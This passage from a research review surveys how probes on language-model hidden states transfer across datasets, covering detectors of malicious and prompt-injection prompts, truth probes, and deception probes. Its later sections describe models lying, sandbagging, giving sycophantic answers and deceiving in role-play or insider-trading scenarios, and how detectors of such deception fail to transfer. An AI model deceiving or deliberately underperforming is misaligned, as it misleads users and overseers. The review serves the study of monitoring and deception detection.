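| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.85 |
| Feature 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.05 |

Feature 2 gets nearly all its weight from dataset B. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 28% of the 50 autoencoder features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% were on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

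Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they would have passed a simple check of whether a feature correlates with the label. One of these six lost 97% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was held out.

A feature that correctly detects a certain kind of attack can still have low retention if only one dataset contains that attack, because the feature will lose its weight without that dataset. Six features depended on Mosscap, which contains nearly all the password-extraction attempts, so some of them may detect password extraction rather than Mosscap's formatting. Retention can also be low because weight moves between features that carry similar information. And since retention is a minimum over datasets, including more datasets can lower it but never raise it.

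When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts from the probe's input, the mean AUROC on left-out datasets with both classes barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently made up for the missing ones, so Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The probe in this analysis also used autoencoder features, and it had a lower LODO AUROC (0.838) than the probe on raw hidden states (0.912).

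Fomin tried removing dataset identity from the raw hidden states. Fomin used the weights of a dataset classifier to find the 16 directions that best separated the datasets, then deleted the component of every hidden state along them. The LODO score fell by 1.75 points, whereas deleting 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 points on average. If the classifier's directions carried only information about the source dataset, deleting them should have left the score unchanged or raised it. The effect also varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. The 16 directions contained 9.2% of the norm of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random directions.

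Fomin takes this as a sign that dataset identity and maliciousness partly share directions, but not as proof that the model entangles them. Some overlap is inevitable because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class, which means that any direction that separates malicious from benign prompts also helps to tell the datasets apart. Methods designed to make classifiers ignore the source, such as reweighting the datasets or training against a dataset classifier, raised or lowered the LODO score by at most one point. The cause of this well-established gap is still unclear.

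### Language proficiency in nine corpora

A large gap also appears with a very different label. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency levels from their essays. They used nine corpora in seven languages and seven models that turn texts into vectors. They measured agreement with the human ratings using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes larger errors more. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The probes averaged 0.587 on a random split and 0.379 under LODO.

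A simple baseline that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336 between the same two tests. The probes' average lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of their advantage did not carry over to a new corpus. Their LODO score of 0.379 is therefore weaker evidence that the models represent proficiency in general than it might seem without the baseline.

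But the drop has more than one possible cause. Five of the seven languages occur in only one corpus, so leaving out that corpus also removes the language from training. The corpora also rate proficiency differently. In one, the ratings come from crowdsourced comparisons between essays, and in another they come from the level of the learner's course. Some corpora also cover few levels. In the Italian one, 96% of the essays are at two adjacent levels, and kappa tends to be lower when the true levels vary little. The probe can therefore score worse on such a corpus than on a mixture of all nine, even if its errors are no larger.

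### Single-class datasets and pooled scores

A dataset with only one class has no AUROC, because there are no pairs of positive and negative examples to compare. Accuracy is recall on an all-malicious dataset (the share of malicious prompts that the probe flags) and specificity on an all-benign one (the share of benign prompts that it doesn't flag). A probe that flags every prompt therefore gets 100% on an all-malicious dataset and 0% on an all-benign one. The same problem affects datasets that are nearly all one class. BIPIA is 95% malicious, so flagging every prompt would give 95% accuracy, compared with the probe's 63.1%.

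*Latent Undertow* used LODO to test five types of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across 29 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. AUROC requires both classes, so the AUROC columns below cover only the seven datasets that contain both. Accuracy covers all 29, weighted by dataset size.

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Pooled AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 77.5% |
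| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 0.845 | 80.0% |
| Neural network, average over all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 79.8% |
| Neural network, learned weighting of all tokens | 0.918 | 0.810 | 81.0% |
| Neural network, maximum over all tokens | 0.879 | 0.839 | 82.1% |

The best mean AUROC is 0.918, compared with 0.998 for a linear probe in cross-validation. Cross-validation used all 29 datasets, including easy comparisons such as Python exercises against attacks, so part of the difference may come from the seven datasets being harder.

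The network with learned weights has the best mean AUROC, the linear probe on 16 tokens has the best pooled AUROC, and the network that takes the maximum has the best accuracy. The differences between probes are small compared with those between datasets. Average accuracy varies by less than 5 points across probes, while each probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across folds.

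Pooled AUROC can mislead when scores shift between datasets, as the previous section showed. LODO adds a further problem because each fold has its own classifier, while AUROC assumes that a single classifier made all the predictions, as *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) points out. Suppose one fold scores its positives 3 and 2 and its negatives 1 and 0, while another scores its positives −2 and −3 and its negatives −4 and −5. Each fold has an AUROC of 1, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75. Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, recommend averaging the folds' AUROCs unless the researcher also wants to penalize scores that are not comparable between folds.

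Fomin's 0.912 is a pooled AUROC over all 17 folds, because averaging per-dataset AUROCs would have excluded the 11 single-class datasets. Some of the gap to 0.996 may therefore reflect shifts between the classifiers' scores. But the probe also ranked prompts poorly within some datasets, with AUROCs ranging from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA.

Single-class datasets can bias a pooled AUROC in another way. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) examines cross-validation that leaves out one example at a time. Leaving out a positive example makes positives slightly rarer in the training data. Models tend to predict values near the training average, so the left-out positive scores slightly too low, and a left-out negative scores slightly too high. On random data, where the AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23.

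Leaving out a whole single-class dataset shifts the class balance far more than leaving out one example. In Fomin's data, the training set is about 41% malicious without LLMail and about 52% without Dolly. Austin and colleagues correct the bias by also removing an example of the opposite class, so that every training set has the same balance. Fomin gave both classes equal total weight in training, which has a similar effect.

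### Sister datasets

LODO is too easy if the training data still contains a dataset closely related to the left-out one. Collins, Li and Nguyen (2026) measured this effect in *Honest Fusion Evaluation for Cross-Domain Deepfake Detection*, using 22 datasets of real and manipulated videos. Several of these share people and original footage, such as the successive versions of a collection called Celeb-DF. They compared ways of combining four existing detectors. Under LODO, choosing a detector separately for each video seemed to beat a simple weighted average. The advantage disappeared when they sorted the 22 datasets into 12 groups, keeping related datasets together, and left out a whole group at a time.

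Such relationships are easy to miss. Collins and colleagues first treated one dataset as unrelated to Celeb-DF, but a later check showed that it contained 48 of the 178 real videos in Celeb-DF's second version. The 29 prompt datasets probably include a related pair too. *Latent Undertow* lists the same online repository as the source of two benign datasets of Python instructions, and all five probes got at least 99% accuracy on both. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of the prompts are exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. Leaving out one dataset does not remove copies of its prompts from the others, so deduplication would probably lower the LODO scores and widen the gap.

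Fomin also left out whole categories, such as all harmful requests or all benign datasets, which lowered the pooled AUROC by a further 2.8 points. The effect was largest for harmful requests. With AdvBench and HarmBench both missing from training, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on each had improved accuracy on the other. But a probe that has never trained on a harmful request has to recognize a new kind of malicious prompt as well as a new source. Grouping datasets by shared origin separates the effect of a new source from that of a new kind of prompt better than grouping them by subject.

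### Thresholds under LODO

Both Fomin and *Latent Undertow* measured accuracy with the threshold fixed at a predicted probability of 0.5. Fomin found that lowering the threshold to 0.01 would have raised the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged prompts that are malicious, from 0.793 to 0.848 across all folds together. This is an oracle result, since it uses the target labels to choose the threshold.

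At a threshold of 0.5, a probe can misclassify nearly every example in a dataset. One of the 29 datasets in *Latent Undertow*, APIGen-MT, consists of benign conversations in which an assistant uses software tools. All five probes flagged at least 97% of them as malicious. On xLAM, another benign tool-use dataset, two of the probes flagged less than 1% of the prompts and the other three flagged between 78% and 99.8%. Neither dataset contains malicious prompts, so these results cannot show whether the probes would still have ranked attacks above harmless tool use or had mistaken tool use itself for a sign of an attack.

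A researcher can choose a threshold without the target labels by running a second leave-one-dataset-out test inside the training data. The researcher holds out each training dataset once, finds the threshold that works best across these held-out datasets, and then uses it on the actual target. This threshold reflects shifts between datasets, which a random split of the training data would miss. It still fails if the target dataset shifts the scores further than any training dataset did.

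## What transfer tests found for truth probes

Some truth probes predict whether a statement is true, and others predict whether an answer to a question is correct, often an answer the model has just written. A model that writes a wrong answer has often failed to recall the right one, so a probe on the model's own answers can score well by detecting uncertainty. Detecting uncertainty is less useful for identifying false statements that someone else wrote. Transfer results are fairly consistent for statements and much less so for answers.

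### Factual statements

Most later tests on statements reuse the datasets that Marks and Tegmark built. Each one has a single topic and sentence template, and the facts are simple enough that the models very probably knew them. Marks and Tegmark also added three rougher datasets from earlier papers.

| Dataset | Statements |
|---|---|
| City locations | "The city of [city] is in [country]" |
| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" |
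| Number comparisons | "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", for numbers between 51 and 99 |
| Negations | The city and translation statements with "not" |
| Compounds | Two city statements joined by "and" or "or" |
| From earlier papers | 1,200 claims about companies, 4,450 assorted claims written by GPT-3, and 31,960 statements of factual recall |

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on four sets of statements: statements about cities, the same statements together with their negations, "larger than" comparisons, and "larger than" together with "smaller than" comparisons. They used logistic regression, the difference in means, and contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method for finding a direction along which a statement and its opposite lie far apart. The models were LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained each probe on 80% of its own dataset and tested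 it on every other dataset in full. Because they centred the hidden states and left out the bias, the accuracies mostly measure the probe's direction rather than a threshold carried over from training.

Probes on the larger models transferred better. On the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, whichever method was used to train the probes, even though the topic, the template and nearly all the vocabulary were different. Translations are an easy test, though, because the true ones are nearly always more probable than the false ones, and a probe trained only to tell likely from unlikely text also did well on them.

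Training on statements together with their opposites raised average accuracy on the other datasets. For city statements, most of the gain was on negated translations, so the probe may have improved just because it was trained on examples with "not". That can't explain why adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, since the other datasets don't compare numbers. On the 70B model, however, the difference-in-means probe trained on cities and their negations did poorly, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

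They also added the probes' directions to the model's hidden states while it judged Spanish translations. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false translations true as confidently as it does true ones. On the 13B model, with cities and negations as training data, the logistic regression direction scored 0.33 and the difference-in-means direction scored 0.85, although the two probes classified translations about equally well. Adding "smaller than" to the training data made probes more accurate on translations but cut the effect of the difference-in-means direction from 0.71 to 0.26. A probe that transfers better as a classifier therefore does not necessarily have a direction that affects the model's output more.

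### Statements with "not"

Negation was an early failure for truth probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann used statements containing "not" to test the kind of classifier that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) put the resulting loss of accuracy at roughly 20%.

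Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024), which Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested further. It involves two directions. A general direction $t_G$ separates true from false statements with or without "not". A polarity direction $t_P$ separates affirmative statements correctly and negated ones the wrong way round. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The hidden state is then roughly

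$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, truth moves its score in proportion to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

The probe transfers if the general direction is stronger than the polarity direction, scores at chance if they are equally strong, and ranks negated statements in reverse if the polarity direction is stronger. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels the polarity direction, $t_P$. The same argument may explain why adding "smaller than" statements helped. The first number is the larger one in true "larger than" statements and the smaller one in true "smaller than" statements. Training on both cancels these correlations, so the probe does not learn to rely on which number is larger, a feature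 that is no use for statements about cities or translations.

Whether the polarity direction or the general truth direction is stronger depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues measured both in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 9%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Transfer to negated statements also improved between the early and middle layers. At layer 8, a probe trained on city statements scored almost perfectly on unseen city statements but had an AUROC near 0 on their negations. By the middle layers, it did well on both. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations in early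 layers, then at right angles to it, and finally aligned with it.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the failure comes from the probe or the model. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, tested them on the negated versions, and counted an AUROC above 0.5 as success.

| Models | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
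|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The type of probe made little difference on the more capable models, so Bao and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the weaker models. The trend is plausible and agrees with Marks and Tegmark's, but the test is coarse. An AUROC of 0.55 would count as success, and they tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, or 13 in the Instruct version, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Some of the failures might have been successes at a later layer.

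Probes transferred better to joined statements. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes that Bao and colleagues trained on single statements ranked both "and" and "or" compounds better than chance on every topic tested. On three topics, the probes did clearly better with "and" than with "or".

### Conversations and instructions

In these datasets, the probe reads the token right after the claim, but in a conversation, other text may follow the claim. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 statements into short conversations in three formats, each ending with the assistant saying something true or false. They then made longer versions with small talk after the claim. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and always tested the probes on topics absent from the training data.

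Ichmoukhamedov and Martens found that linear probes trained on bare statements transferred well to short conversations but poorly to longer ones. Training on a short conversation instead did not help. The threshold cannot explain the poor transfer, because they centred the hidden states separately for each format and topic.

Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly when every conversation ended with the same instruction to consider whether it contained a lie. A control instruction to count letters also helped, but less. So transfer was poor partly because the last token came after different kinds of text, and partly because nothing prompted the model to keep the truth of an earlier claim available at that token.

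Putting an instruction before the statement also affects transfer. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on bare statements generally transferred badly to statements with the question. The exception was simple facts and their negations, where transfer was poor at only a few layers. Differently worded questions gave very similar directions, so the large change came from adding a question rather than from its wording.

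Adding the question also changed which datasets shared a direction. Probes trained on arithmetic did poorly on most factual statements without the question, but with it they transferred almost perfectly to simple facts, negations and compound statements. The tasks that benefit differ between model families, so adding the question is not a general fix for poor transfer. Still, a transfer matrix measured on bare statements may not apply to the same statements inside a prompt.

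### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues built most of their harder tasks from the same city facts, so that difficulty could vary while the required knowledge stayed the same. In one task, each statement gives a count of how many cities on a short list are in a particular country. With two cities on the list, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an AUROC of about 1.0 on unseen examples. The same probe reached only about 0.6 on lists of five, and most of the drop had already occurred with lists of three. With two cities, the model may avoid counting because it can check whether both are in the country.

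Scores fell in the same way on arithmetic. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, scored lower on equations with two operations and lower still on those with three. A probe trained on two operations still scored only about 0.65 on three.

Poor transfer only partly explains these low scores, since even a probe trained on lists of five cities reached only about 0.75 on unseen lists of five. Poulis and colleagues left comparing probe scores with the model's own performance to future work. If Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cannot determine whether the count is right, its hidden states do not contain the label, so no probe can recover it from them.

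### From one question dataset to many

The first tests that used answers gave the probe both correct and wrong ones to tell apart. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, using 49 datasets from 17 tasks on Llama-2-7b-chat. Their probes used the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, instead of the full hidden state. They held out eight datasets that covered answering questions from memory, summarization and sentence completion.

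| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Difference in means | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82.3% | 77.1% | 63.0% |
| TruthfulQA | The eight datasets | 54.4% | 50.7% | 63.3% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | The eight datasets | 69.2% | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| All 49 datasets | The eight datasets | 79.1% | 71.6% | 68.7% |

Probes trained on TruthfulQA, a popular choice at the time, fell almost to chance on other datasets and did worse than asking the model whether the answer was right. Since the test measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, some of the drop may come from shifted scores rather than a useless direction. The gain from training on 41 datasets is more convincing, because Liu and colleagues chose the attention heads and all other settings without using the eight target datasets. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of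 examples from each, since ten per dataset gave about the same accuracy as 800.

The same approach, using the difference in means, reached 77.1% on Mistral-7B and 73.9% on Llama-2-13b-chat. Asking Llama-2-13b-chat directly gave 72.7%, so the probe added little on that model.

The remaining gap to probes trained on the target datasets varied widely. With logistic regression, it was 3 to 6 points on the three datasets of questions answered from memory and 26 points on XSum, a dataset of news summaries. GPT-4 wrote the wrong summaries, while the correct ones came from the original dataset, so a probe trained on XSum may have learned to recognize GPT-4's writing. If so, the shortcut was narrow, since adding the other summary dataset to the training data, which Liu and colleagues built in the same way, raised accuracy on XSum by less than 2 points.

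Bao and colleagues trained probes only on simple statements. On Llama-3.1-8B, these probes scored above chance on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU. Clean, easy statements can apparently be better training data than examples from the target dataset, since the model does not know many of the answers there.

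A probe can score above chance and still be far from reliable. Bao and colleagues had the model write 20 answers to each TriviaQA question and kept those that the probe judged true. This raised the share of correct answers from 55.3% to 64.1%. Their figures imply that the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones.

### A model's own mistakes

The most pessimistic results come from probes that predict whether the model's own answer is correct. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on a wide range of datasets in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, and Azizian and colleagues say the probes failed to generalize. To find out why, Azizian and colleagues used seven datasets: three of general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one on reading comprehension, one on biology and two on arithmetic and math word problems.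 Their main results are for logistic regression on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they found similar patterns on two other models and at an earlier layer.

Probes trained on any of the three general-knowledge datasets transferred to the other two. For most other pairs of datasets, AUROC dropped considerably. Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5, but TriviaQA and Natural Questions were above 0.7. Pairs with more similar directions tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

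"Orthogonal" is too strong here. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so directions with a similarity of 0.3 or 0.4 would be far from unrelated. The correlation of 0.59 means similarity accounts for only about a third of the variation in transfer (0.59² ≈ 0.35).

Their other tests support the claim better. When they trained a probe on six of the datasets, its AUROC dropped substantially on the seventh. A mixture of 16 small neural networks did no better. Even the best weighted sum of the other six directions, found using the seventh dataset's labels, fell short of a probe trained on that dataset, so combining directions from the other tasks could not supply the missing part.

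One probe trained on all seven datasets performed nearly as well as the specialized probes. This isn't evidence of a shared truth direction, because the same result could occur even if each task had its own direction. If the hidden states of each task barely vary along the other tasks' directions, the sum of the seven directions works on all seven tasks, but that gives no reason to expect it to work on an eighth. Adding the weights of the seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the datasets together.

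Azizian and colleagues also measured how poor transfer affects a threshold's error rate on an unseen task. They aimed to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers. With the default threshold, they accepted 34% on average, and 69% or more in a fifth of the runs. A more cautious calibration method, designed for several tasks, lowered the average to 9%, but it also lowered the share of correct answers accepted from 52% to 24%.

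Transfer results were less discouraging for reasoning models, which write long solutions with several intermediate answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. The probes were small neural networks, though tuning reduced many of them to linear probes. The table gives AUROCs on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the calibration error in brackets. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability that the probe assigns and the share of answers that are correct.

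| Trained on | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (harder problems) | AIME (competition problems) | KnowLogic (logic puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

The probes seem to rank answers fairly reliably across logic and mathematics, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that they do not transfer reliably between the two. The probe trained on logic puzzles lost only 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.10 on MATH, and on AIME it matched the probe trained on AIME, which scored 0.80. Poor transfer does not explain the low scores in the last column, because even the probe trained on KnowLogic scored only 0.67 there. Calibration transferred poorly. On AIME, the logic probe's probabilities were off by 0.31 on average,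 so anyone using them to decide when the model can stop reasoning would have to recalibrate them.

### Removing shortcuts in the answers

Correct answers may be shorter or more confidently worded than wrong ones, which gives probes a shortcut. To block this shortcut, Bhandari and colleagues had their probes predict whether the "True" or "False" appended to each answer was right, rather than whether the answer was correct.

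| | "True" appended | "False" appended |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

All four combinations were equally common in training, so neither answer length nor the appended word can predict the label by itself, even if every wrong answer is long. For comparison, Bhandari and colleagues trained ordinary probes to predict correctness from the last token of the answer. Every probe was trained only on TriviaQA. HaluEval is another set of questions on which models tend to make things up.

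| Model | Test data | New label, neural network | New label, linear discriminant analysis | Ordinary label, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| | PopQA | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
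| | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The neural networks trained with the new label had a higher AUROC than the ordinary ones in five of the six transfer tests. On Gemma and Llama, they transferred better despite scoring lower on TriviaQA itself. This pattern would be expected if the ordinary probes relied on shortcuts specific to TriviaQA.

But a neural network can get around the balancing. It can learn that a long answer followed by "True" means 0 and a long answer followed by "False" means 1, and this combination predicts the new label as well as length predicted correctness. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may do something like this. A linear probe can't form such combinations, so the linear column is the cleaner test. The linear probe also beats the ordinary networks in five of six transfer tests, though by only 0.01 to 0.02 on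 PopQA. The new label therefore seems to help, but some of the benefit could come from the token position, which changed along with the label.

### Which changes truth probes survive

| Change between training and target data | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Topic of a simple statement | Good in models with 13 billion parameters or more |
| "Not" | Good from the middle layers of capable models, reversed in early layers |
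| "And" and "or" | Above chance, better for "and" |
| Small talk after the claim | Poor, much better with a fixed closing sentence |
| A question about correctness before the statement | Good for simple facts at most layers, otherwise poor |
| Counting or further arithmetic steps | Poor, but the label is hard to decode even within the dataset |
| Another dataset of general-knowledge questions | Moderate to good |
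| Another kind of task | Usually a clear loss, smaller after training on dozens of datasets |

The studies that found poor transfer also tended to use smaller models, a single layer or the model's own answers, so the results in the table are hard to compare directly. Still, most of them fit a simple account, in which a truth probe transfers when the model has computed whether the claim is true and that information is present at the token the probe reads. Changing the topic doesn't affect either condition. Small talk removes the information from the last token, and counting may prevent the model from computing whether the claim is true. In early layers, the model has not yet combined "not" with the rest of the sentence.

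This account explains little about the model's own answers. With those, the probe may be detecting uncertainty, and uncertainty about a half-remembered name may differ from uncertainty about a calculation. That would explain why probes transfer between general-knowledge datasets but not to mathematics. It would also explain why Liu and colleagues, who supplied the answers, got better results from mixing tasks than Azizian and colleagues did. An equally good explanation is that Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets and Azizian and colleagues on six. None of these studies compares supplied and model-written answers to the same questions, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

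It also assumes that there is only one thing for the model to treat as true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods.

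## What transfer tests found for lying and deception probes

The sentence "I do not know the answer" is honest if a model cannot answer the question and a lie if it can. Researchers can label a truth dataset by checking each statement against the facts, but for a lying dataset they must also establish what the model believes, what the prompt told it to do, and whether it had a reason to mislead anyone.

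### Beliefs, instructions and incentives

A model is usually said to lie when it asserts something it believes to be false, so an honest mistake is not a lie. Researchers infer the belief from behaviour. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) follows the benchmark *Liars' Bench* in taking a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. In practice, researchers ask a question neutrally and then again in a situation that encourages lying. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five neutral answers to each question and dropped the question if the model got it wrong.

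This method assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question this in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the prompt changed what Gemini believes about itself, its claim to be Qwen is not a lie.

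Role-play instructions cause a similar problem. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a guard who knows about a security breach and must answer the President's questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described the guard's posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing a story. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK, although the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

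Giving a model an incentive to lie can also mislead researchers about whether it is being deceptive. In an early version of one *Liars' Bench* dataset, the user says that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help to build a biological weapon. A model that knows the answer and picks a wrong one counts as lying. Gemma-3-27B often picked a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which suggests that it may not have been trying to deceive the user. Smith and colleagues are mainly concerned with strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. Most of the datasets below contain lies in the broader sense, and in many of them the prompt asks for the lie.

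### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues built a matrix for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that includes both truth and lying datasets. Each probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state averaged over the model's answer.

| Datasets | What the model says | Counts as a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth | A claim, after the user asks for a fact | A false claim |
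| Ethical truth | Whether an action that the user describes is wrong | A wrong verdict |
| Sycophantic lying | An answer to a science or mathematics question, after the user has suggested one | An answer that the model switched to in order to agree with the user |
| Expectation-inverted lying | A claim, after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest | A true claim |
| Insider trading, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and role-playing | The model's own response in a scenario that encourages lying | A deceptive response |

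Every probe scored above 0.95 on unseen examples from its own dataset. Probes trained on one of the five truth types transferred well to the others (0.99 from definitional to empirical truth, for example) and to some of the three honesty benchmarks in the last row, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. Probes trained on the lying datasets also failed to transfer to the truth types. The one trained on sycophantic lies scored 0.60 on definitional truth, and the one trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the truth types, the reversed score mentioned earlier.

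To build the sycophantic dataset, Ying and colleagues first asked the model questions from MMLU without any context. If the model answered A, for example, they asked again with a biography in which the user claims a doctorate and says the answer is D. They recorded a lie if the model switched to D. The matching honest example has the same question and biography, but the user suggests A and the model answers A. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe cannot tell them apart by detecting agreement. However, the user's suggestion contradicts the model's original answer only in the lies. A probe trained on this dataset could therefore learn to detect that the user seems to be wrong, without detecting anything about the lie.

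The low scores of the truth probes are harder to explain away. In one version of the dataset, Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so every lie is a wrong answer and every honest example is a right one. A general truth probe should separate them, but the results hardly changed. The scores may be low partly because some switches are not lies. The model switched its answer on only 8.5% of the questions, and more often when it had been unsure, so it may sometimes have changed its mind after hearing from an apparent expert. Chat training also seems to lower the scores. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version (both with a stronger penalty on large weights than in the main matrix).

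In the expectation-inverted dataset, true and false statements all come after the same instruction to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement violates that instruction, so it is labeled a lie, though it wouldn't be one under the usual definition. A perfect truth probe would therefore score 0 on this dataset, and a probe trained on it should rank true claims as lies elsewhere, which roughly matches the 0.28 score. The truth probes' scores of about 0.55 are more informative because they mean that, under this instruction, the probes no longer ranked statements by truth in either direction.

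### Apollo's probe and five small models

The best-known positive result is in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research. They trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using simple facts, each of which appears twice as the model's answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. The probe therefore has to distinguish the two cases by the instruction, not the fact. On the role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging datasets, its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. These are transfer scores, since none of the three datasets resembles the training facts.

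Apollo also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found an error in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. The error did not affect the AUROCs.

In August 2026, a researcher used Apollo's three datasets to compute a 3×3 transfer matrix for each of five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Within datasets, the mean AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.91 across the models. The 30 transfer cells averaged 0.468, and 11 of them were below 0.5. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging did worst, scoring between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models. Apart from this reversal, transfer was typically near chance, with the other 25 cells averaging 0.52.

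Model size is only one of several differences from Apollo's test:

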